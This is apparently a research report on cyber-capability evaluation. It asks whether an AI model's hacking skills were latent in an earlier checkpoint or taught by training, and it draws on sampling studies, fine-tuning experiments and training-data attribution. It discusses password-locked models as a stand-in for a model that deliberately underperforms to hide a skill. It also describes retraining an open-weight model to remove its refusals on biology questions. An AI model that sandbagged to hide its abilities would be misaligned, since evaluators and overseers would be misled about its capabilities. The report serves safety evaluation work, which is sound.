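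Evaluators can look for this by measuring each step separately, starting the checkpoint partway through an attack with the earlier steps already done. This also tests the assumption that steps are independent. Real attacks often violate it, because a wrong idea about the flaw spoils every later step. If the checkpoint can complete each step but never the whole attack, it probably lacks reliability. If it always fails at the same step, that step is the best candidate for a capability that training added. Benchmarks that divide an attack into stages make these tests easier. ExploitBench has 16 steps, and *Cybench* (2024) breaks its capture-the-flag tasks into subtasks.

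A checkpoint may also fail for reasons unrelated to security. Wu and colleagues had to convert many of the starting models' answers into the format the grader required, because a correct number in the wrong notation would have counted as a failure. Similarly, a base model in a hacking test may never issue a command in a form the scaffold can parse. A few examples in the prompt might fix that, or the evaluator could choose a checkpoint that has already learned to use tools.

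Other errors make a checkpoint look more capable than it is, and more sampling makes them worse. If a grader wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000, after 1,000 attempts 63% of the problems the model can't solve will appear solved. A weak grader for an exploit test might count any crash as success. A capture-the-flag task's hidden string may have leaked into the pretraining data through a published solution, and with enough attempts the model may recite it. Evaluators can replace the hidden string and run the successful input against a repaired version of the program. They can also read the sessions that led to rare successes, as Yue and colleagues did for mathematics.

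What counts as one attempt in a hacking test is not always clear, because a single session can contain many tries. In CyberGym, for example, the model can submit an input to the grader and learn whether it worked. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), the developers' report on a set of cyber models, says that the base model kept resubmitting inputs and used the grader's responses to guide its search. The post-trained version needed fewer submissions. Evaluators should therefore give both versions the same limit on submissions, along with the same token budget.

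### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a base model with its post-trained version on hacking tasks at large *k*. The closest studies report success on single attempts. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes cyber training that raised a large Qwen 3.5 model from 29.6% to 58.1% on CyberGym, with one hour per task. According to the paper, the gain shows that training contributed substantially beyond what the original checkpoint could already do. Training made the model much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but single-attempt scores can't show whether the original model already had the skill.

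Two very different models could both have scored 29.6%. One always solves the same 29.6% of tasks and never solves the rest, so extra attempts don't raise its score. The other always solves 28.2% of tasks and has a 2% chance of solving each remaining task on any attempt, so with 256 attempts per task it would solve more than 99% of those too. If the earlier version were like the first model, most of the later model's gain would be new capability, whereas if it were like the second, nearly all of the gain would be greater reliability.

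*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) names pass@k as its main measure, but its benchmark results are for single attempts. The training also used 486 successful sessions recorded from two other models, so a gain at large *k* might reflect what the trained model learned from those sessions. *Cybench* reports the best of three attempts, but after three failures the success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Even after ten failures, it could be as high as 26%. Ten is the number of attempts the AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview on its simulated company network.

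The time required is a likely reason for the gap. Running all 1,507 CyberGym tasks 256 times, with an hour for each attempt, could take about 386,000 hours of sessions for each version of the model. An evaluator could still learn something from a smaller experiment by choosing 50 tasks that the finished model solves reliably and the checkpoint failed at first, then giving the checkpoint 256 attempts at each. This would take up to 12,800 hours, which many machines could share. Scattered successes that held up on inspection would suggest that the skill was latent. If every attempt failed, the upper bound on the checkpoint's success rate would be about 1.2% for each task and 0.023% for the average across all 50.

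## Fine-tuning experiments: bringing out a skill or teaching it

A little extra training may show that a checkpoint had a skill even if it failed at the task however often an evaluator sampled it. Suppose a model never writes a working exploit, but often does after training on ten worked examples. Ten examples seem too few to teach exploitation from nothing, so the model probably had most of the skill already. The reference checkpoint here is the model just before the extra training.

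How well the result supports that conclusion depends on how often light training brings out a latent skill and how often it produces the same gain in a model that lacks the skill. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking the skill is equally likely to be latent or missing, and light training brings out a latent skill 90% of the time. If the same training also worked on 10% of models without the skill, a large gain would make it 90% likely that the skill was latent. If it worked on half of them, that probability would be 64%. Light training could easily work that often when the model lacks something small, because it can supply one missing step, show the model the format the grader requires, or teach it to wait for a tool's output.

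### Skills that researchers hid

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested when fine-tuning could bring back skills hidden behind a password. They fine-tuned a coding model with 7 billion weights to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

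On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more to learn from than a single letter. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and some skills came back even though the researchers had locked them with a different password.

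Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, the locked model performed better than Llama but well below its hidden level, even with more demonstrations. Good demonstrations could also fail if they were hard for the model to imitate. On the task of explaining code errors, training on reference explanations never restored full performance, but training on answers from the model's unlocked version did.

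Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden skill in programming, where the locked model still succeeded sometimes. It recovered much less in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that almost never succeeded, so training had few good attempts to reinforce. For the hardest hacking tasks, an evaluator may have neither good demonstrations nor occasional successes to train on.

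In later tests on password-locked models, Hofstätter and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best. Putting examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked moderately well, but directly adjusting the network's internal signals didn't work.

These experiments probably make skills that nobody hid look easier to elicit than they are. A password lock is a simple rule, and the researchers had specifically trained the hidden behaviour, so it may have been unusually easy to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues checked part of this with a small network trained from scratch in its locked state. Unlocking it took two to four times as much data as unlocking a network they had locked by fine-tuning, though the total was still small. A model that deliberately underperforms might also hide a skill in more complicated ways, so a failed attempt to elicit the skill doesn't prove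 that the model lacks it.

### How much a small amount of training can teach

The password-locked models all had the skill, so they can't show how often light training would help a model that lacked it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* approaches that question by letting training change only a small number of randomly chosen weights, which limits how much the training could teach. It reports that changing 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half the gain from full fine-tuning, and changing thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

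At the common precision of 16 bits per weight, 100 weights can hold 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. That is enough for a note on answer format but not for a course in exploitation. Ten thousand weights can hold about 20,000 characters, or several pages, which is enough to describe a specific technique. A large gain from training 100 weights is therefore stronger evidence of a latent skill than the same gain from training 10,000.

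*Bits That Count* compares models that have relevant knowledge with models that don't. It reports that when a skill is latent, a few bits from a single example can unlock much of a model's maximum performance, and that controlled experiments tied this pattern to the model's prior knowledge. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, but not hacking. The results make it less likely that a missing skill would be mistaken for a latent one on ordinary tasks, but they don't show how often that would happen in exploit development.

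Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the best-known case of a large gain from little data in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on one problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems. Nearly all the other problems they tried alone also raised the score by about 30 percentage points or more. The exceptions were problems the model hardly ever got right.

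Another successful problem is to find how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. Before training, the model answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, in 57.8% of 128 attempts, and 12.8, the answer in the key, in 6.3%. Training therefore rewarded a slightly wrong answer to a problem the model could nearly always set up correctly, so the example can't have taught it much mathematics.

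In another version of the training, correct answers earned nothing, and the training only pushed the model to produce more varied text. The score still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the rise from 36.0% to 73.6%. Part of the improvement was in format. Wang and colleagues think that with some examples the model may mainly have learned to present its answers properly, and that this also explains much of the gain from the full set. To the extent that the gain came from formatting, the original 36.0% understated the model's mathematical ability. That ability was largely latent in this checkpoint.

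The number of examples is a poor measure of how much training a model received. A model trained on one problem made 1,024 attempts at it in every step, or about 1.4 million by step 1,400. Its success rate on that problem was close to 100% before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept improving after that.

### Learning from recorded hacking sessions

The cyber experiments used much longer examples. Researchers at Amazon Web Services ran two of them, both on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, they built 658 working capture-the-flag challenges from a public teaching archive and had two other models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, attempt them. They kept 486 successful sessions, covering 274 challenges, and fine-tuned Qwen3 to imitate them.

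The same team also tried training without any working challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 solutions that competitors had published. One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 played a contestant and another played the computer. The contestant was given only the challenge. The second copy, which had the published solution and the hidden string, made up plausible output for each command and gave a small hint when the contestant was stuck. This produced 9,464 simulated sessions for training.

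Both studies tested the trained models on 323 challenges from three public collections, with these single-attempt success rates:

| Model | Before cyber training | After CTF-Dojo (486 sessions) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The CTF-Dojo result looks like elicitation, but the training data may have been large enough to teach a good deal. Its 486 examples produced most of the gain that Cyber-Zero got from nearly twenty times as many. However, each example was a session that could run to 32,768 tokens, so together they may have contained as many as 16 million tokens of commands, output and reasoning.

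Much of what Qwen3 learned from the recorded sessions could have come from the models that produced them. One of those models, DeepSeek-V3-0324, scored 30.3% on the same tests, well above any of the Qwen3 models before fine-tuning. The 32B Qwen3 model scored slightly higher than that after training, but it could still have been copying, because the training set included only successful sessions. Some sessions also drew on human expertise, because the researchers gave the recording models published solutions as hints where they could find them. The hints raised the share of training challenges that Qwen3-Coder solved from 23.9% to 32.5%. The researchers later removed the hints and checked a fifth of the sessions for traces of their wording, but any commands based on a hint would still be in the recordings for Qwen3 to imitate.

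The relationship between scores and the amount of data is also hard to interpret. In CTF-Dojo, scores rose almost in proportion to the number of sessions, and training on 100 sessions didn't improve the 14B model. Elicitation should produce most of its gain early, so this looks more like teaching. However, the researchers went through the data only twice, in batches of 16, so they updated the weights about 12 times for 100 sessions and 61 times for the full set. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, trained on their few demonstrations many times. The model trained on 100 sessions may have needed more updates rather than more examples. The team could have tested this by giving every version the same number of updates.

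The quality of the sessions also matters. After fine-tuning on roughly 950 simulated sessions from a tenth of Cyber-Zero's challenges, the 14B model solved 58.2% of the easiest collection, slightly less than the 60.4% it solved before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 486 CTF-Dojo sessions instead, the same model solved 71.4% of it. Slow progress with one set of examples therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

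Cyber-Zero also comes close to testing whether ordinary programming practice would have been enough. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a model that other researchers had trained to fix software. Before any cyber training, its 32B version scored 12.7%, while a comparable Qwen2.5 model without the software training scored 23.2%. They conclude that software engineering skills don't transfer to security. The 7B version is a reason for caution, because it scored zero after failing to follow basic instructions. Cyber training raised it to 16.7% and raised the comparable 7B model from 10.8% to 16.8%. Since the two finished almost level, much of SWE-agent-LM's larger gain probably came from learning to follow instructions again.

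### Practising on code-breaking

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of copied skill, because the model learns from its own attempts. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to recover hidden text by exploiting weak or misused encryption. Their program, Random-Crypto, can generate unlimited variations on 50 types of challenge. The model could run Python code up to four times per attempt, and training lasted about 250 steps of 32 attempts each.

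The reward had separate parts for solving the challenge, running code without errors, calling the tool correctly and formatting the answer, so the researchers could follow each of them during training:

| What the attempt achieved | Start of training | End of training | When it improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid call to the tool | about 95% | about 95% | No change |
| Code ran without errors | about 39% | about 56% | Mostly in the first 30 steps |
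| Answer in the right format | about 40% | nearly 80% | In the first 50 steps |
| Challenge solved | 10% | 30% | Gradually throughout |

At first, the model often wrote code that could have solved the challenge, then invented an answer without waiting for the result. In those cases it could already do the code-breaking but had to learn to use the tool. The share of challenges solved kept rising steadily long after the quick gains in format had ended, so the model was also learning something else. That could have been new methods or more reliable use of old ones.

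In the headline result, the trained model solved 88% of test challenges at least once in eight attempts. Muzsai and colleagues give two baselines for this figure, 35% in their introduction and 10% in their results. The 10% matches the untrained model's score on all 50 test challenges, but they say the later scores come from the easy ones. The 35% baseline also fits the training record better, because if 10% of single attempts at easy challenges succeeded at the start, eight attempts should usually have solved more than 10% of them.

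The test challenges were new, but they came from the same 50 types as the training challenges. On picoCTF, a broader collection, success within eight attempts rose from about 10% to 18% when the training had included hints and hardly changed when it hadn't. The agent couldn't properly handle the files that came with 95 of the 120 challenges, which limited how much transfer the test could detect. The study gives good evidence that the model learned to use its tool on this kind of problem, but it doesn't settle whether the model already knew the cryptographic methods.

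### When heavy training changed little

OpenAI ran a larger experiment on gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released in August 2025. Anyone can retrain such a model, so the company wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can spend millions of dollars on computing. The researchers used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to train a nearly final version of the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it access to a command line and a web browser.

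The score on professional-level challenges, which the team had kept out of training, rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints. The team also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful sessions from a stronger internal model, an approach close to CTF-Dojo's, and saw no improvement. In case the other model's style was too hard to imitate, they had gpt-oss rewrite each message in its own words, which didn't help either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model remained below "High" cyber capability, the company's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm.

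Expensive training did little for gpt-oss, while 486 sessions raised Qwen3 32B by ten points. Wallace and colleagues report that most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and dropped promising approaches too soon. It already had extensive training as a general agent, so more practice of that kind could add little. If that is right, part of Qwen3's gain may have been general agent skill that gpt-oss already had. But the studies used different models, data and tests, so the comparison can only suggest this.

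OpenAI's parallel experiment in biology shows that retraining can have a very different result when a model is limited by something other than skill. On one set of biological threat questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from training with the browser. Neither change could raise the cyber scores much, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and browsing seldom helped.

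gpt-oss may have had latent hacking skill despite the small gain. Wallace and colleagues extended a curve fitted to its results and estimate that about 367 attempts per challenge would be enough to solve 75% of the professional set. If so, the model could sometimes solve many of those challenges, even though neither reinforcement learning nor imitation made it solve them reliably. The training set was also small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The experiment rules out an easy route to a large gain for this checkpoint, but it is weaker evidence about what a different training set could bring out.

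### Which controls would separate the two

None of these cyber studies separates teaching from eliciting. The most useful addition would be a second copy of the checkpoint that gets equal training on agent tasks unrelated to security, such as repairing software or managing files. Its training sessions should match the cyber sessions in length and scaffold, and come from the same stronger model. Suppose the checkpoint solves 20% of hacking tasks, the copy with cyber training 32% and the copy with other training 28%. Eight of the 12 points gained would then require no security training, and the other four would depend on the cyber content. SWE-agent-LM isn't an adequate substitute for this copy, because it had learned a different way of working and had partly lost the ability to follow instructions.

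The remaining four points could come from new knowledge or from old knowledge that the examples brought out. To find out, the evaluator could give the same cyber training to a model that knows less about security but learns equally well, ideally one pretrained the same way but without security material. If that model gained as much, the examples must contain enough to teach the skill. If only the original model gained, its earlier knowledge was necessary. Smaller models are a poor substitute because they tend to learn less from any training. In CTF-Dojo, the 8B and 14B models each gained 5.6 points and the 32B model gained 9.9, which could mean that the largest model had more latent skill or that it learned faster.

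Evaluators could also leave a whole type of flaw out of training, for example by training on web applications and testing on memory-handling errors. Lessons about particular flaws should help mainly with similar ones, whereas a skill the model already has may come back broadly, as it did in the password-locked models. The Amazon team excluded the competitions used in its tests from training, but its training and test sets covered the same six categories of challenge. OpenAI held back the hardest challenges rather than a type of flaw. A broad gain could also come from better general habits, so this test works best alongside the non-cyber copy. A narrow gain doesn't prove that training taught the skill, either. When Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked multiple-choice skills, recovery varied between subjects even though all the skills were latent.

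When the training sessions come from a stronger model, the fine-tuned model may have copied that model's skill. To check, the evaluator can train another copy of the checkpoint only on the checkpoint's own successes, found by repeated sampling without hints. These can't introduce another model's methods, so a similar gain would point to elicitation. If the checkpoint never succeeds, the evaluator could instead use the stronger model's failed sessions, which show the format, the tools and the general routine without a complete solution, though they may contain some correct steps. If a model improves almost as much from failures as from successes, the solutions can't have been the main thing it learned. Failed sessions would take little extra work to collect, since even DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved only 30.4% of CTF-Dojo's challenges without hints.

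## Tracing a skill to its training data

A model pretrained without security material can serve as a control in fine-tuning experiments, and it would also show directly what that material contributes. If the original model can write exploits and this one can't, the missing documents account for the difference. This kind of evidence therefore comes from comparing the model with a version trained the same way but without certain data, rather than with an earlier checkpoint.

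Training that version is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to estimate how it would have turned out. Estimating how particular training data affected a model's behaviour is called training data attribution.

### Matching, estimating and removing

The easiest method is to search the training data for passages that resemble what the model wrote. OLMoTrace, a tool published in 2025, does this across trillions of tokens. If a model writes an exploit and the search finds nearly the same code in a public write-up, the model may have memorised it, and its success may reflect contamination more than skill. But a match doesn't show that the model would have failed without that write-up, since it could have learned the same technique from others. Finding no match is also weak evidence that the model worked out the exploit itself. A relevant write-up may have used different words,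 or the model may have combined general facts about how programs manage memory.

Influence methods instead use the gradients from training to estimate how the model's behaviour would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in training. A document can score high on this estimate without resembling the model's output. The score is still a prediction and can be wrong.

The only direct way to test whether a model would have a skill without certain documents is to remove them and train it again. The experimenter also needs a control run with the same amount of other data removed, because a model trained on less data may get worse at everything. Both runs need several repeats, because scores vary by chance. In one experiment on arithmetic, three control runs solved 143, 146 and 155 of 200 problems, so a drop of four or five problems after a deletion could easily be chance. Each result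 applies only to the set of documents removed, so testing 100 sets takes at least 100 training runs.

### How an influence score works

Suppose that *f* measures some behaviour of a model with weights θ, such as the log-probability it gives to a set of working exploits. The influence of a training example *z* on that behaviour is

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the model's loss on the example. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the opposite direction to this gradient. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for the other examples, because a weight moves little if moving it would make the model much worse on the rest of the data. ∇f(θ) converts the change in the weights into a change in the behaviour. *From Reweighting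 to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention, in which a positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the behaviour. Some other papers reverse the sign.

The formula's estimate is accurate for small changes in weighting but gets worse as more of the data is removed. Suppose a model has a single weight, and training fits it to five values, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, by minimising the average of half the squared distance. The weight settles at their mean, 6. The influence of the value 10 on the weight is then 4, and removing one example out of five means multiplying its influence by −1/5, so the predicted change is −0.8. The mean of the remaining values is 5, so the actual change is −1. If we remove both 8 and 10, the predicted change is −1.2 and the actual change is −2.

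Applying the formula to large networks introduces other errors. It assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would also have about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use rough approximations of it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets influence as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

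### Following the training run

Another family of methods drops the assumption that training has finished at a low point, and follows the updates that actually took place. If an example *z* appeared at step *s* of a run with *T* steps, the predicted change in the final loss from leaving it out of that step is

change in loss ≈ η_s · ∇ℓ(final model)ᵀ · [∏ (I − η_t H_t)] · ∇ℓ(z at step s)

The last term is the gradient of the example's loss at the step when the model trained on it, and the learning rate η_s sets how far that step moved the weights. The product has one factor for each later step. Each factor accounts for how that step's update changes the small difference in the weights, which may shrink or grow. The gradient at the final model converts the resulting difference into a change in loss.

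This version of the formula fits plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. An example can therefore keep affecting updates long after the model has seen it. Deng, Hu and colleagues worked out a correction in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) and checked it by leaving out examples and retraining. For GPT-2, at one learning rate, the correction raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.43 to 0.83. For a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion weights, the correlation at the highest learning rate rose from 0.16 to only 0.28. The remaining error was larger when the learning rate was high and when many steps separated the example from the end of training. This makes it harder to trace a skill to pretraining, because the model saw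 most of the documents that might matter thousands of steps before training ended.

The usual way to check such predictions for groups of data is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The experimenter retrains the model many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the data. For each subset, the method predicts the change in loss by adding up the scores of the removed items. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 is what chance would give. If a method predicts the order A, B, C, D for four removals and retraining gives A, C, B, D, the LDS is 0.8. Because only the order counts, a method can get a perfect score while predicting every effect to be twice its real size.

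### An arithmetic skill, traced through training

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested how well these methods explain a skill as a model acquires it. They trained small language models from scratch on an equal mix of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms: worked examples in a fixed layout, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short pieces of code. It included several kinds of two-step calculation but never an addition followed by a multiplication. They tested the models on 200 problems of that missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

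Models that had seen no arithmetic solved none of the 200 test problems, and a search found none of the problems in the web text. The main model, with 152 million weights, solved all 200 a third of the way through its training. A smaller one, with 86 million weights, solved 189 by the end of its training. The models had therefore learned to combine operations in an order that no training example showed.

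To find out which data was responsible, Lee and colleagues used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through every training update, including AdamW's running averages. Over the smaller model's full run, nearly 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined because the quantity MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even 0.4% growth compounds to a factor of about 10^53 over 30,518 steps. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With twelve removals in each check, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

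Short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, at which it solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the test problems, and continued training from each for 100 steps. They repeated each stretch 48 times with a random 1% of the data removed. The median LDS was 0.99 in three stretches and 0.86 in the one that started with 17 problems solved, just as the skill was appearing. Stretches of 25 steps on the smaller model also scored 0.97–0.99, so the larger model doesn't explain the improvement. With smaller batches, the smaller model's scores fell from 0.57–0.94 over 100 steps to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400.

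Even this limited check takes a lot of computing. Repeating one 100-step stretch 48 times uses about 1.2 billion tokens, roughly two-fifths of the tokens used in the model's full training run. Checking scores for the full run with the same number of removals would take 48 full runs.

The scores also predict only changes in loss, which is not enough to explain how the model learned the skill. Over a single stretch of 100 steps, the loss fell while the number of problems solved hardly changed. A high score identifies data that mattered to the model's predictions over those steps, given everything it had already learned.

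A simpler method compares gradients at a single checkpoint. It ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, as expected, yet its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, which shows that plausible results can be unreliable. An evaluator might similarly find exploit write-ups at the top of the list of influences on a model's exploits, but without a retraining check, that list would be little more than a guess.

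### Single documents and kinds of data

Rankings of individual 512-token blocks of text applied only to the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size or the optimiser but kept the same blocks, the correlations between rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the random seed gave similarly low correlations. A claim that one particular write-up taught a model to hack would therefore need strong evidence, since another run on the same data might have depended on different documents.

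The scores did show consistent patterns by kind of data across runs. Worked examples and isolated facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of the highest-scoring 5% of blocks. They were about equally over-represented among the 5% that the method rated most harmful. The model's loss was sensitive to both kinds of data, which could raise or lower it, so the scores alone couldn't show whether either kind helped overall.

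To measure that, the researchers deleted each kind entirely. They started from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, removed an eighth of the blocks and trained on the rest for eight passes, with three seeds for each deletion:

| What they removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
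| A quarter of the web text | 163 |

The web-text result is hard to interpret because removing web text also raised arithmetic's share of the training data from 50% to 57%. The loss from removing isolated facts is probably real. Three seeds were too few to rule out chance in the results for code and for descriptions in words.

Deleting the worked examples is not decisive, because those examples used the same layout as the test. When the researchers gave these models problems in other layouts, accuracy swung from 99% to near zero. The model without worked examples had solved 17 problems before this training and none after it, so it had lost some ability, which may well have been the ability to answer in the required layout. Giving it the same problems in another familiar layout would help to show whether it could still calculate. A hacking experiment could go wrong in the same way. If an evaluator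 deletes all the recorded hacking sessions, the model may lose the ability to respond in the format its scaffold requires and score zero, whatever it still knows about security.

Isolated facts don't have this problem, because they share neither the layout nor the two-step structure of the test. Without them, the model solved 22 fewer problems, so practice on the components seems to have helped it with the combination.

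In the same study, Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, neither containing arithmetic, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. Before that training, neither model could solve any of the problems. Afterwards, the model pretrained on code solved 130 and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. An evaluator using either pretrained checkpoint as the reference would have called the skill trained in, but pretraining on code had prepared the model to learn it faster. Attribution within the arithmetic phase can't show this, because it only scores the data in that phase.

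This result is relevant to the suggestion that hacking ability is a by-product of learning to program. Code in the pretraining data could make later security exercises more effective, even if the pretrained model could not exploit anything. Ruis and colleagues make a broader claim in the title of a 2025 paper, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On that view, documents that show how to carry out a procedure help a model solve problems whose answers appear nowhere in the data. The arithmetic result is consistent with this, but it covers only one kind of problem and very small models.

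### Whether high-scoring data really matters

A study of grammar provides better evidence that influence scores can identify useful data even when it doesn't resemble the test. Dai and colleagues trained five models of 67 million weights on Wikipedia text and measured their preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones, across 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain it, about 2.5% of the text. They then deleted those sentences and retrained from scratch with the same starting weights and data order.

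Deleting the sentences the method selected lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and in every model. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Deleting the selected sentences also lowered accuracy more than deleting the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon barely affected the others, with a median loss of 0.3 points, so the method had not simply picked sentences that help with every phenomenon. A search for exploit write-ups could therefore miss much of the training text that contributes to a model's hacking ability. Text that discusses no attack, such as a careful account of a memory error, may contribute more than its wording suggests.

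Luo and colleagues got a less encouraging result from fine-tuning. They studied how often four open models, with 1 to 7 billion weights each, declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence scores to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting those examples or counting them twice had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in them changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

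The scores had therefore found examples that could shift the behaviour if someone changed their content, but the model hardly depended on the original content, possibly because the remaining examples included substitutes for the deleted ones. The same could easily happen with a hacking skill, since security write-ups repeat each other a great deal.

The grammar study does not contradict the failure of full-run scores in MathaMAGICal, because its test was easier. Dai and colleagues only needed their chosen 60,000 sentences to matter more than random ones, and did not have to predict how the effects of many small removals would rank. An evaluator who wants to know roughly what kind of text supports a skill can use scores that are far too inaccurate to assign credit to individual documents.

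The choice of method also affects the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven base models, each fine-tuned on five datasets, including one of programming problems. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's measure of similarity in meaning, or shared words. These groups agreed little with one another, and the rankings from gradients and from similarity in meaning were almost uncorrelated. Given two documents, the scores from one group predicted which of them another group would rank higher less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, except between the methods that used shared words and those that used similarity in meaning.

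Schoenegger and Roth didn't test which methods were right, so the disagreement between them doesn't show that gradient scores are better. Their reading of examples suggests that word-matching often relied on repeated phrases in the instructions. That could easily happen with hacking sessions, which share opening instructions and tool messages whichever flaw is involved.

Gradient methods can also favour training examples with similar wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the calculation usually starts from one particular output. They replace that output with a direction in the network's internal signals that represents a broader idea, and score training examples by their effect on it. One of their fine-tuning datasets mixed ordinary code with code containing security weaknesses. When they removed the examples their method picked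 out and trained again, the model's tendency to give malicious answers fell substantially. They didn't measure whether the model became better or worse at hacking.

### Removing a subject from pretraining

When the question concerns a whole subject, a developer can skip the scores, delete everything on that subject from the training data and train again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published experiment of this kind. It tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons, using a public set of exam questions as a harmless stand-in.

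The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train. To filter the training data, they first checked documents against a list of key terms, which was enough to keep over 90% of them. In the more selective version of the filter, a small classifier examined the rest, using less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version used no classifier and removed every document with at least two of the key terms, or 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. The filtered models went through the remaining data slightly more than once, so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model.

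The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required them to judge each answer separately. Their general knowledge did not measurably decline. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose knowledge had only been suppressed after pretraining. Light training can bring back a latent skill, as it did in the password-locked models, so this resistance is good evidence that the knowledge was largely absent.

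The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A deletion experiment on hacking would therefore need to control what the model can look up during the test. A model trained without security write-ups could use a web browser to find one and follow it, so its score would be weak evidence of what the write-ups had contributed in training.

Filtering whole documents can also miss a lot. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, they compared deleting medical documents with deleting only the medical words and passages inside documents. They measured the damage by how much computing a model trained on unfiltered data would need to do equally well on medical text. Matching their largest model took about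 a thirtieth of the computing they had used to train it when they filtered by document, and less than one seven-thousandth when they filtered by token. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

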